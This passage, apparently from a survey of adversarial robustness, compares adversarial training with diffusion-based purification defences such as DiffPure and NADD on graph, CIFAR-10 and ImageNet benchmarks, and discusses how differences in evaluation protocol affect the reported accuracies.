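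On graphs, adversarial training lost less accuracy when the type of attack changed. Gosch and colleagues trained one GPRGNN on PR-BCD and another on LR-BCD, a version that limits changes around each node. On Citeseer at a budget of 0.25, the LR-BCD-trained model was 3.4 points less accurate under PR-BCD than the model trained on that attack. Under LR-BCD, the PR-BCD-trained model was 1.6 points behind the other. This is a mild test because the two attacks are closely related.

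### Where adversarial training stands

In 2022, Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 68.6% for the best adversarially trained model in their comparison, which had used extra training data. Since then the order has reversed. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 analysis of the RobustBench catalogue has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, while DiffPure's robust accuracy has fallen to 47.7%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

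The protocols differ, mostly in the purifiers' favour. The RobustBench figures come from AutoAttack on deterministic classifiers, so they wouldn't fall if an image counted as a failure whenever any of several repeated attempts succeeded. The purifiers' figures come from separate papers, often with only a few hundred test images. NADD has 59.5% robust and 90.2% clean accuracy with one purification per image, under PGD with full gradients. For purifiers whose training takes the classifier into account, reported accuracies reach 72.9%, but under attacks that may have been too weak.

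The leading adversarially trained model therefore beats NADD on clean images as well, although NADD's classifier was trained for accuracy alone. Purification damages clean images, which can lower accuracy by more than specialisation raises it. NADD does beat the average adversarially trained model in the catalogue on both measures. Part of the leading model's advantage may come from a larger network and more training data, so the comparison doesn't show that one module is better than two when size and data are equal.

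On ImageNet at 4/255, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 has 37.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while DiffPure with the same type of classifier has 28.1% under DiffAttack. NADD's 44.2% under AutoAttack is five points above the best of the four adversarially trained models its designers chose for comparison, but a drop half as large as the one PGD caused on CIFAR-10 would erase that lead. Those four models also don't represent the whole field. The robust ImageNet classifiers that Wang, Zheng and colleagues used in 2026 include newer architectures, such as ConvNeXt and Swin, as well as the 2020 ResNet-50.
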